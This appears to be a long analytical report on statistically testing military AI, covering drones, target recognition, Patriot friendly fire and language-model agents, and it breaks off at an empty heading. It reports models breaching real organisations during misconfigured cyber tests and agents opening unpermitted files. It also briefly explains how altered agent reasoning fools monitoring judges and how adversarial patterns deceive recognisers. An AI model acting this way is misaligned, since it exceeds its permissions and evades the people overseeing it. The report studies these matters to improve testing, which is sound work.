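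The driverless taxi company Waymo has since come close to the smaller number, 275 million, reporting more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. But it drove those miles while serving the public, so they could not have informed the decision to begin. The total alone also does not settle the question of deaths, because the 275 million figure applies only if none of the miles included a death. More common events are much easier to measure. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. Even in that study, small samples caused trouble in Austin, where Waymo's overall crash rate came out 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

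Most military requirements are far less strict than one failure in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because forces trade some safety for protection from the enemy. Testers can easily check a claim that a drone completes 90 per cent of its missions on a test range. Ashmore (2014), writing at a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that one can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli allow an exception even for the billion-to-one requirement, which testers could check in about 16 days if a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Testing recognition software, though, requires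 somebody to know the right answer for every picture.

The infeasibility results matter most for rare disasters, such as an interceptor attacking a crewed helicopter. To show that this happens in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 encounters without such an attack. It is better to design the system so that nobody has to rely on such a claim. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, and plants also had separate safety mechanisms. An interceptor's backup could be a simple, separately tested device that blocks attacks in air corridors used by friendly aircraft.

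### Getting more from each live trial

Testers have several ways to learn more from a limited number of flights, and each one replaces some flights with an assumption. In a *designed experiment*, they vary several conditions at once according to a plan. For example, they might compare day with night, open ground with netting, short range with long, and calm with wind. These conditions make 16 combinations, so flying each combination twice takes 32 flights and gives every comparison 16 flights on each side. If the testers instead changed one condition at a time from a standard setting, they would need 80 flights to get 16 on each side. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, supports such designs as a way to get the most out of scarce resources. The National Academies Press's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) suggests small screening tests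 beforehand to help plan the main one.

The saving depends on the conditions having mostly separate effects. A learned model might fail only when netted vehicles, darkness and wind occur together, and the plan includes just four flights with that combination. The design also doesn't change the number of failure-free flights needed to prove a given reliability. If the ministry wants proof of 90 per cent reliability in each of the 16 combinations separately, it needs 29 clean flights in each, or 464 in total.

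In a *sequential test*, testers check after every flight whether they can stop. Suppose the contractor says the drone is 98 per cent reliable and the ministry wants to reject anything at 90 per cent or below, with about a 5 per cent risk of error on each side. Under the standard rule, the drone passes after 35 successes in a row, and each failure raises the number of successes it needs by 19. Testers reject it if it fails twice in its first five flights or three times in its first 25. A conventional test with the same limits on risk takes 89 flights, while the sequential test takes an average of about 54 for a 98 per cent reliable drone and about 38 for a 90 per cent reliable one. According to *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2*, contractors usually develop these tests to meet reliability requirements in military specifications. The tests work only if testers score each flight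 before the next one, follow the stopping rule instead of stopping when the results look good, and allow only repairs that restore the original design.

*Bayesian* methods combine new results with earlier evidence. Suppose the drone completed 40 out of 40 flights with its developers at the controls, and evaluators decide that each of those is worth half a flight by ordinary crews. They then start with the equivalent of 20 successes and need only eight more clean flights to reach a 95 per cent probability that the drone is at least 90 per cent reliable. With no earlier evidence, they would need 28. This reduction depends entirely on the choice of one half. If the developers avoided bad weather, their 40 flights might be worth almost nothing, and eight clean flights would be too few to reveal the mistake.

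A company's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will work. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous products and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92 per cent after ten successes. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. An evaluator should also allow for being wrong about the evidence, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) treat formally in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an expert is 95 per cent sure that a drone fails on at most one mission in ten. In the worst case, the drone fails on one mission in ten if the expert is right and on every mission if the expert is wrong, so the expert should expect it to fail 14.5 per cent of the time.

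Simulated flights can also stand in for live ones, but if the simulation models fog badly, 10,000 simulated flights through fog all share the same error, so their results are correlated. The number of checks against live flights limits the claims a simulation can support. If it correctly predicts the outcomes of 29 out of 29 live flights, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. By itself, that can't support a claim that the real drone fails once in 1,000 flights, even if all 10,000 simulated flights succeeded. Testers would need a further argument, for example from well-understood physics, that the simulation is accurate in conditions where nobody has checked it.

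All these methods need people who can judge their assumptions. The National Research Council stresses that someone who knows both reliability engineering and statistics has to adapt the methods to each system.

### When an update resets the count

Trials are evidence about the version of the system that was tested, and may not apply after it changes. The safest default is to restart the count from zero after any change, but this would be wasteful if the change were a new paint colour. A more practical rule is to reset the count only for claims that depend on the changed part. Retraining the recognition model, for example, would reset the count for claims about recognition but not for claims about the motors. If nobody can say what a change affects, the count should be reset for every claim.

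Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers who fix a failure in safety-critical software should not drop it from the test record and keep the old successes, because a bad fix can do unlimited harm. Engineers may want to do this because they feel that a fix can only improve things. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that a fix has added no new fault except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

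Resetting the count can also let an unreliable system pass if the team keeps trying. Suppose a team fixes something after each failure, restarts the count and declares success once the drone completes 29 flights in a row. If the drone is 90 per cent reliable and the fixes have no effect, it will still complete 29 in a row after about 200 flights on average. The final run looks exactly like a successful zero-failure test. To avoid this, testers should freeze the version, announce the test in advance and report every earlier attempt alongside it.

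### What "thousands of tests" can show

Anduril says its engineers run thousands of tests a year. If 3,000 tests of one drone with one version of its software all succeeded, they would support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability, provided each was a full mission in varied conditions with a pass criterion written beforehand. With 30 failures, they would still support a claim of 98.6 per cent. That would be excellent for a cheap reconnaissance drone, so a company could publish those failures without embarrassment.

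If the same 3,000 tests covered 20 products, and each product went through ten versions in the year, each version would get 15 tests. Fifteen tests without a failure support a reliability of only 82 per cent. If ten of the 15 were software checks on a bench, the five remaining missions would support only 55 per cent. These splits are invented, since Anduril hasn't published the real ones. The tests may have been useful for finding faults, which is what Anduril mainly claims for them, but they can't be added together to show that any one product is reliable.

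The number of Altius air launches is missing, and the same arithmetic shows how much it matters. Two crashes in 400 comparable launches would support a reliability of 98.4 per cent, while two in four would support only about 10 per cent.

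## Why do systems that did well in tests fail in the field?

Trial results reliably predict how often a system will succeed in the field only if missions resemble the trials. When a system meets conditions unlike those in which its developers trained or tested it, which engineers call *distribution shift*, its success rate can fall sharply even though the system itself has not changed.

Take a drone that completes 98 per cent of its missions in clear conditions and 40 per cent when an enemy jams its radio and navigation signals. If testers jam one flight in ten, they should expect a score of

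0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92%

A brigade whose enemy jams seven missions in ten should expect

0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 40% = 57%

Flying more tests with the same mix of conditions would only make the estimate of 92 per cent more precise. The mix can even lead a ministry to buy the wrong drone. A rival drone that completes 90 per cent of its missions with or without jamming would score slightly lower in the test, at 90 per cent against 92, but much higher when the brigade used it, at 90 per cent against 57.

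If testers report clear and jammed flights separately, the brigade can weight the two success rates by its own mix of conditions. But most of the weight then falls on jammed flights, which have the least data. In a test of 100 flights with ten of them jammed, four successes under jamming are compatible with a true rate of 12 to 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The brigade's expected success rate could then be anywhere from 38 to 81 per cent, even if the 98 per cent rate for clear flights is exact. Reweighting also can't account for a condition that nobody tested.

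### Training data from the wrong angle

An experimental US Air Force target-recognition program did well on data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, Defense One reported in December 2021 in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

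The stated confidence is the more worrying of the two figures. A recogniser that gives 90 per cent confidence on 1,000 pictures should be right on about 900 of them, but at Simpson's rate this one would have been right on 250. Developers often use confidence as a safeguard. The software shows marks that score above some threshold and refers the rest to a person. This works only if unfamiliar pictures get low scores. But the software calculates its confidence from the same learned numbers as its answer, and ordinary training does nothing to lower the score on kinds of pictures missing from the training set.

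Simpson gave round figures in a talk. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case doesn't show which change caused the failure. The failure also happened during a test, so it hurt nobody.

Armed forces find it harder than car makers to fill gaps in their training data. They may have many overhead pictures of an adversary's missile launcher but almost none from any other angle, and they can't arrange to photograph it from the side. Many developers therefore generate artificial pictures from real ones. These can supply the missing angles, but any mistake in how the generator draws the launcher also enters the training data.

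The program has ended, and the rules now partly address the problem. The Pentagon's 2024 manual describes a hidden test set of unfamiliar pictures, which can expose this sort of weakness. In 2022 the Air Force gave the commander of one of its test groups a second job as its chief of AI test. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) welcomed this but called for a senior official who reports to the Secretary of the Air Force and has the money and authority to change practice across the service.

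A 2025 Air Force trial, sometimes mentioned alongside the 2021 case, can't show whether software is now better at recognising targets from a new angle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes software that matched aircraft and weapons to known targets, which is a different task from recognising them.

### Heat, wind and hills

In July 2026 the US Army took about 10,000 people and more than 90 technologies and concepts to Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert, according to *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS. For ten days they fought mock battles against a unit based there that plays the enemy. The temperature reached 50.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026).

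Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, overheated if it hovered for long while its operator searched for a target. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett said in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) that the company's staff had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do about it. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's procedures, software and cooling. Batteries elsewhere ran down and would not recharge, and soldiers wrapped antennas in T-shirts soaked in iced water, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the news site Minval.

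Wind and hills caused other failures. Gusts carried drones behind rocky ridges, where they lost their links. The scouts, who were used to the flat plains of Colorado, sometimes had to carry an antenna up a hill to restore a link, which could give away their position. After a long wait for its battery to charge, a drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took another ten minutes to launch. Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of the same size in under a minute, Sky News Arabia noted, also drawing on the Journal.

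How much the soldiers could carry also limited their use of drones. On the first day, scouts tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, and afterwards they settled on two batteries. How long a drone can keep watch when a vehicle carries its spare batteries is a poor guide to how long it can do so for a team on foot.

The exercise supports only limited conclusions. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but soldiers flew shorter distances partly because they shared the airspace with other aircraft. The Army kept the makers' staff out of the training area, which made the trial more realistic but made it harder to tell equipment faults from operator mistakes. Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, said it had little time to train the soldiers. Some equipment performed well. The water-cooled Perimeter 8 drone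 worked day and night, and scouts flying the Neros Archer reported no crashes after they began using a tripod antenna. According to the Journal's account, AI did little to help the drone operators, so the exercise produced more evidence about batteries and radios than about recognition software.

The heat should not have surprised anyone. The Army held the first of these exercises in 2020 at Yuma, Arizona, where it was so hot that aircraft tyres burst on the runway, according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). The officer in charge said that if the Army could accomplish its mission there, it could do so almost anywhere on Earth. But success in the heat doesn't show that equipment will work in the cold, since a fan that keeps a processor from overheating in Arizona does nothing for a battery in an Arctic winter.

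### An enemy who adapts

An enemy who keeps losing vehicles to a drone will look for a way to stop it, whereas natural conditions such as desert heat don't change in response to the drone.

Anduril sent about 40 of its first Ghost helicopters to Ukraine early in the war. Russian jamming frustrated the soldiers who flew them, and a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite-navigation jamming could derail a flight plan. Anduril's spokeswoman replied that everyone was having problems with jamming then. The company admits both Ghost and Altius had problems, and says jamming left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15 per cent, as Chomsky reported.

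About 100 Altius drones followed in 2023. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024 because they kept losing their links and missing their targets, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front* and TurDef's *Ukrainian Security Service SBU Halts Altius UAVs' Operation*. Anduril maintains that its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. Both accounts could be accurate, because 100 drones with a hit rate of 12 per cent would still hit 12 targets. Somebody would have to publish the number of launches to settle the question.

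Later reports on the Altius are more favourable, though most come from interested parties. Britain's defence ministry, which in March 2025 announced a £30 million contract to send more of the drones to Ukraine, told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. The navy uses them around the Black Sea, where the terrain and probably the jamming differ from those at the front, so its satisfaction doesn't refute the SBU's experience.

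Anduril also used feedback from Ukraine to redesign the Ghost, and delivered the new model, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. Janes, a publisher of defence information, reported that it has a second battery and a new layout that allows more range, endurance and payload. Anduril says that the Ghost X met performance standards in Ukraine and in the US government's jamming tests. If so, the company learned something useful from the first Ghosts, but the soldiers who relied on them had to deal with their failures.

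Protection against jamming also becomes less effective as the jamming evolves. The Wall Street Journal (2024) reported that by October 2024 this was happening to the methods Ukrainians used to harden their drones. Some newer drones navigate by landmarks instead of satellite signals, as IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes. Jamming can't block a drone's view of a landmark such as a river, but fog can hide it and snow can change how it looks, so testers of these drones have new conditions to cover.

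A test result against jamming should therefore include the date of the test and a description of the jammer. If the enemy brought in a better jammer and the imagined drone's success under jamming fell from 40 to 20 per cent, the brigade's expected success rate would drop from 57 to 43 per cent, even though the original test was sound.

### Friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These were two of the 11 engagements in which American units fired, or 18 per cent, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory.

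Patriot did very well against the missiles it was there to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged eight of its nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles to be successes and the ninth a probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, a system can leave 99.995 per cent of friendly flights alone and still aim nearly a fifth of its engagements at friendly aircraft. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 61,000 friendly flights without a mistake to show that the rate of such shootdowns was below one in 20,500.

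The crews ran Patriot in a largely automatic mode suited to heavy missile attacks, but the attacks in 2003 were light. Data links were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone", in the board's words. Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile were too broad, because they covered missiles worldwide instead of just those Iraq might have. It also concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

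Patriot doesn't really belong among systems that did well in tests, because testing had already revealed many of the problems. The electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Hawley found that Patriot had also misclassified aircraft in several operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training never covered it. Instead, the training taught them to trust the system, which encouraged automation bias. Operators had also spent 12 years preparing mainly for ballistic missiles, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had faded, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

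More tests would have done little good here, because nobody had used the existing results to set limits on the system's use. The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators. Corridors have few drawbacks, but if a person has to approve every shot, the battery responds more slowly to a mass missile attack, which is what the automatic mode was for.

### Deceiving image recognition

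An enemy can also alter objects to fool a recogniser. Somebody with a copy of the model, or of a similar one, can calculate which changes to a picture lower its score for "tank" the fastest, print them as a pattern and attach it to a real tank. To a person, the pattern may just look like ugly decoration. An enemy can likewise make a wooden shed score highly as a missile launcher, so that the side using the recogniser wastes munitions on it.

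Crude methods can also fool a system. In a DARPA trial described in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, eight Marines tried to reach a robot without its software detecting them. Engineers had trained the software on people walking. Two Marines somersaulted towards the robot, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The software detected none of the eight.

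The Marines were acting as a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make a system fail. To measure how well such tricks work, testers have to decide beforehand what the team knows (the model's internal numbers, say, or only what an enemy could observe), what it may alter and how much time it has. They also need a control, such as an unpatterned version of the same camouflage. Suppose the reconnaissance drone's software finds 90 of 100 bare vehicles, 80 of 100 under a plain tarpaulin, and 30 of 100 under the same tarpaulin printed with the red team's pattern. The cloth accounts for 10 of the additional misses and the pattern for the other 50. Without the plain tarpaulin, testers would have attributed all 60 to the pattern. They should also repeat the comparison outdoors at several distances and angles, since a pattern that works on a screen may fail when the camera sees it small,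 tilted and muddy.

Testers can't put these results into the zero-failure rule, which is valid only if trials are a fair sample of future missions. An enemy searches for the worst case and then repeats it, so twenty-nine successes against ordinary vehicles don't limit how often the system might fail against vehicles painted to defeat its software. A red team that succeeds has found a real weakness, but failure shows only that this team found nothing in the time it had, against that version of the model. Browne and Bailey want evidence from red teams and stress tests to count in judging whether an AI system is ready for combat. Armed forces have good reason to keep the scores secret, because a list of patterns that defeat the software would be as useful to an enemy as to a tester.

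### What simulation can add

Simulation lets testers change the mix of conditions easily. They can jam seven flights in ten, or all of them, without disturbing anyone's navigation. They can surround nine enemy missiles with 41,000 friendly flights, which no test range could do. After the Iraq war, evaluating a whole Patriot battalion required simulators that fed the real equipment realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

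To validate a simulation, testers record its predictions for each condition before the live flights, then compare them with the results. Suppose it predicts 98 per cent success in clear conditions and 70 per cent under jamming, and testers fly the real drone 20 times in each. The drone completes all 20 clear flights but only eight of the jammed ones. If the true success rate under jamming were 70 per cent, eight or fewer successes would occur in about one in 200 such tests, so the simulated jamming is almost certainly too weak. The simulation may still be good enough to use for clear conditions.

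Developers can then adjust the simulation until it reproduces the eight successes in 20 flights, but they can no longer use those flights to check it, just as they can't test a model on the pictures used to train it. To check the adjusted simulation, developers need new flights, preferably against a jammer that wasn't used in the adjustment.

Hürriyet Daily News reported that Brigadier Karen Peek, whose British brigade took part at Fort Irwin, found a freely acting opponent more demanding than a scripted simulation. The Defense Science Board had a similar concern when it recommended training Patriot crews on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Human opponents in the simulator can supply some surprises, but they still have to guess what a real enemy would do.

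### What only the field can show

Advocates of early fielding reply that testers can't encounter some conditions outside a war. Jamming is their best example. Testers can't freely jam satellite navigation at home because airliners also use it, and test ranges don't have Russian engineers changing the jamming signal every week.

In a June 2024 test, the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by the American company Shield AI, flew within 1,000 metres of jammers with no effect on the aircraft, co-founder Brandon Tseng told Government Executive (2024). NATO and American sceptics, who had seen other drones fail, still insisted on a trial against the actual enemy. The V-BAT passed Ukraine's jamming tests after eight months of changes, and the company says it flew more than 35 missions there in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If 35 missions had all succeeded, with the same version of the drone and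 in comparable conditions, they would support a reliability of 92 per cent.

This is a good argument for limited field trials. A few units get the system, know what hasn't been tested, and keep another way of doing the job in case the system fails. Engineers work alongside them, as Anduril says its own did in Ukraine, and record failures as well as successes.

The need to learn in the field doesn't justify skipping tests that anyone can run at home. A heated chamber can show whether a hovering drone will overheat, and flying it behind an ordinary hill can show what happens when it loses its link. The Army found these problems at Fort Irwin while nobody's life depended on the drones, but a maker could have found most of them earlier. The need to learn in the field also doesn't justify placing a large order before the first results are back, because every unit would then be part of the experiment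 and none would have the older equipment to fall back on.

Combat also provides poor evidence of how well a system works. A drone that disappears behind a treeline may have been lost to jamming, wind or a software fault, and it can't transmit the data that would show which. Units that give up on a system stop producing data about it, so the remaining reports come from units it suits. Companies then choose which figures to advertise. One critic quoted by The Kyiv Independent said that firms without success in Ukraine embellish their record because "nobody can fact-check".

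Distribution shift also applies to combat records. A drone that worked against Russian jamming over Ukrainian farmland in 2025 might fail against Chinese jamming over the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan's army would still need to test its Altius drones over water, in humid heat, against the closest imitation of China's jammers it can build.

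## Can language models and AI agents be tested by the same methods?

Language models and AI agents can be tested by the same methods as systems such as drones, up to a point. Testers can give a chatbot 1,000 questions with known answers and count the mistakes, much as they count a drone's failed missions. But a drone has a narrow job, and testers can list many of the conditions it will meet. A chatbot has to respond to whatever its user types, and an AI agent also chooses its own steps towards a goal. This makes it hard to define a representative sample of their future work, which most statistical testing methods depend on.

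### What armed forces now use

Intelligence analysts were early users of language models. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of them, across 18 American agencies, were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises public and commercially available information and answers questions about it. The CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", who may be insightful but also makes things up.

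The Pentagon now offers commercial chatbots to its whole workforce through a portal called GenAI.mil. The Department of War lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models, and clears the portal for sensitive data. More than 1.3 million people used it in five months, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, which cites the Pentagon's website. Seven companies have also agreed to bring their AI to classified networks. These figures show that the tools are popular, but they don't measure how often the answers are right.

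It is harder to establish whether language models helped choose targets in the 2026 Iran campaign. The Pentagon's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which lets users identify targets, weigh responses and track the results. Software can find a launcher in a satellite picture without a language model, so Maven's use in a war doesn't settle the question. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports the Pentagon AI chief's account of Maven's growing uses, but it doesn't settle the question either.

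The clearest official account of such tools inside Maven during the war comes from the chief data and AI officer of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026). Engineers sat beside the operators and had to produce a working version of each tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 in the first two weeks (The Vanguard USA, *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, 2026). One summarised diplomatic cables that might affect access to bases or airspace. Another took 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements, which used to take four or five people hours. About half the tools are still in use. Nobody outside the command has confirmed the numbers, and they measure speed, not whether a summary leaves out something important, such as a closed airspace.

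The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as a joint effort with three of its regional commands, and its first uses include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The official release, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The release also promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but doesn't specify any tests or a pass mark.

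Agents are also spreading outside this programme. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official says that many defence offices are deploying agents and that staff can build their own. The official was enthusiastic but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. Poor tracking would also limit testing, because a test office can't examine an agent it doesn't know about.

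### Twenty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare an option for a commander, such as searching a database, comparing two reports and converting coordinates. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and the steps don't affect one another, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. Nearly one option in five would contain a mistake, even though each step is very reliable on its own.

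| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To get all 20 steps right 95 per cent of the time, the agent needs a success rate of 99.74 per cent at each step. To show that under the zero-failure rule, testers would need nearly 1,200 trials of every step without a failure. If they test the whole task instead, they need only 59 runs without a failure, but a failed run doesn't by itself show which step went wrong.

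The steps of a real agent affect one another, which can raise or lower the 82 per cent. If an agent misreads its orders in one task out of 100 and gets all 20 steps of that task wrong, but makes no other mistakes, it still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average. But it also completes 99 per cent of its tasks correctly, because the errors all fall in the same few tasks. An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes would complete about 90 per cent of its tasks correctly.

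The agent could also do much worse. Testers usually check a step by giving it correct inputs, but in service each step works with whatever the previous ones produced, and that material accumulates. If each of the first ten steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time and each of the last ten 97 per cent, the agent completes 67 per cent of its tasks. Testers cannot tell which of these cases applies by testing the steps separately.

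Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company Infosys, argues that a language model can perform only a limited amount of computation for each word or piece of a word it produces, so some tasks are too complex for it to get right. Defense One quotes his advice to take "extreme care" with problems that require accuracy. This limit applies to what the model works out by itself. An agent can pass a hard calculation to an ordinary program, so testers then have to check whether it does so reliably when it needs to.

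### The assumptions behind ordinary tests

Richard and colleagues' August 2026 study is the most systematic attempt discussed so far to find out which test methods carry over to agents. They reviewed 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct practices. They then examined the assumptions behind each practice about the system under test. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that the ordinary properties of agents weaken all eight.

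| Group | What established tests assume | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each class | Combine actions in ways nobody listed |
| | Testers know its inputs when they design the test | Choose their own sources |
| | It connects to a fixed set of tools | Gain tools and helper agents after the test |
| It stays stable | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Build each step on the last and remember earlier runs |
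| | Evidence holds until somebody declares a change | Change as their memory fills, with no new version |
| | Its objective stays fixed | Reorder priorities as events unfold |
| It can be understood from its parts | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Pass each other free-form messages |
| It can be supervised | A person has the understanding, authority and time to step in | Work faster than people can follow |

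In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes moves for military units. It suggests sending a maintenance unit to another support area. It also suggests moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts proposals by type would put both under "reassign a unit", try one and assume the other works too. But the second would expose the main force when it is most vulnerable. Testers can list every unit and data feed, but not every proposal an agent could make from them.

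The study's example for stability is a hypothetical agent that keeps track of the ships around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent gives the new officer a mix of sensor data and its own inferences, and the officer can't tell them apart. The agent's memory has changed since it was tested, so its behaviour may have changed too. But nobody has installed a new version, so nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the test valid, but it would also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

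In an example from the third group, one agent plans supplies for an operation, another plans strikes and a third plans reconnaissance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the plans assume different positions and timings for the same forces, so they don't work together. Testing each agent alone would miss this. Staff officers used to find such conflicts when they talked to each other, but an agent that merges the plans has replaced those conversations.

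The last group is about people. An agent that reallocates units continuously also determines how many proposals each officer must review, and officers have the least time for each one in the busiest hours of a battle. The approval rate rises both when the agent improves and when officers stop reading the proposals, so a high rate is not evidence of good supervision. The study recommends recording when officers reject a proposal and why.

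These examples are thought experiments. Richard and colleagues based their conclusions on documents and about a dozen interviews, mostly with people they knew, and they ran no agents themselves. They say classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. So the study gives good reasons to doubt the old methods, but it does not measure how badly they fail.

Human staffs break most of the eight assumptions too. Two planning teams given the same problem produce different plans, and people remember, reinterpret their orders and misunderstand each other. Armed forces cope by training officers, giving them responsibility gradually and running exercises for the whole headquarters. These methods are closer than component tests to how one might assess an agent. The comparison is limited because every headquarters that uses the same model may make the same mistake at once, whereas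 two officers seldom do.

### What testers can still claim

The study recommends making narrower claims. Testers might support a claim that a named version of a planning agent, starting with an empty memory and using eight listed tools, can propose supply routes for one brigade. No current evidence could support the broader claim that the agent is reliable. The narrower claim sets an operating envelope like an aircraft's, but specifies a role instead of a range of altitudes. Such an envelope is harder to write than one for a driverless car, because testers can list weather and road types but not an enemy's tricks.

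Testers also have to judge how an agent reached its answer. An agent might recommend the right route after reading a file it had no permission to open, or after inventing a report that happened to be true. A test that scores only the recommendation would pass that agent. To catch these failures, testers have to review a record of every search, message and tool the agent used.

Reading thousands of such records by hand is slow, so developers often have another language model judge them. The study treats this as a way to sort records, not as a basis for certifying a system. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every kind of task. In another experiment, changing an agent's written reasoning while keeping its actions the same raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes could exploit this weakness.

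Some limits don't depend on the model's judgement. A separate, ordinary program can check each action before it takes effect and block any that breaks a written rule. For example, it might block a unit from moving within six hours of an attack unless an officer signs. Testers can verify this program in the traditional way because it has a specification. But it can enforce only precise rules, and "don't endanger the main attack" is too vague.

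Repeated runs show how much an agent's results vary. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90 per cent of tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten, while the second has a 90 per cent chance of success on every task. A single run through the 100 tasks can't distinguish them, but if testers run each task five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 90 tasks and the second on only about 59. A commander can avoid giving the first agent the ten tasks it fails, but the second could fail any of them. Testers have to reset the agent's memory before each run for this comparison to work, so they also need a separate test of what happens as memory builds up.

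Staff could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested and periodically give it the same inputs as the one in service. If the answers differ, the accumulated memory is a likely cause, though ordinary variation could also explain a few differences. Staff can then change one remembered item at a time, with everything else held constant, to find which one changes the answers. The study's remaining claims about stability hold only if staff can quickly correct a false memory, including every copy and summary that other agents have made of it, which is often difficult in current systems.

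Agents that will work together need to be tested together. In one experiment that the study cites, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. This shows that testing each model separately isn't enough, but the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail, because the attacker was free to choose how to combine the models. To test a group, testers can plant a known mistake in one agent's message and watch whether the others correct it or repeat it with more confidence.

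The study sets out ten narrower claims covering the first three groups. According to the study, the claims about a bounded role, correct paths, enforceable rules and measured variation are recoverable if the methods mature, but many of the methods are still described only in preprints. The study did not assess supervision. Testing supervision requires experiments with people and a measured baseline for the agent, because nobody can tell whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how often the agent is right.

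Tests of agents can themselves do damage. Richard and colleagues mention failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluation programmes, which the companies disclosed in July 2026. Anadolu Agency reported that month that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. Somebody would see a drone fly off its test range, but an agent can leave its test environment unseen if it has an internet connection that nobody has noticed.

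### The Chinese ship

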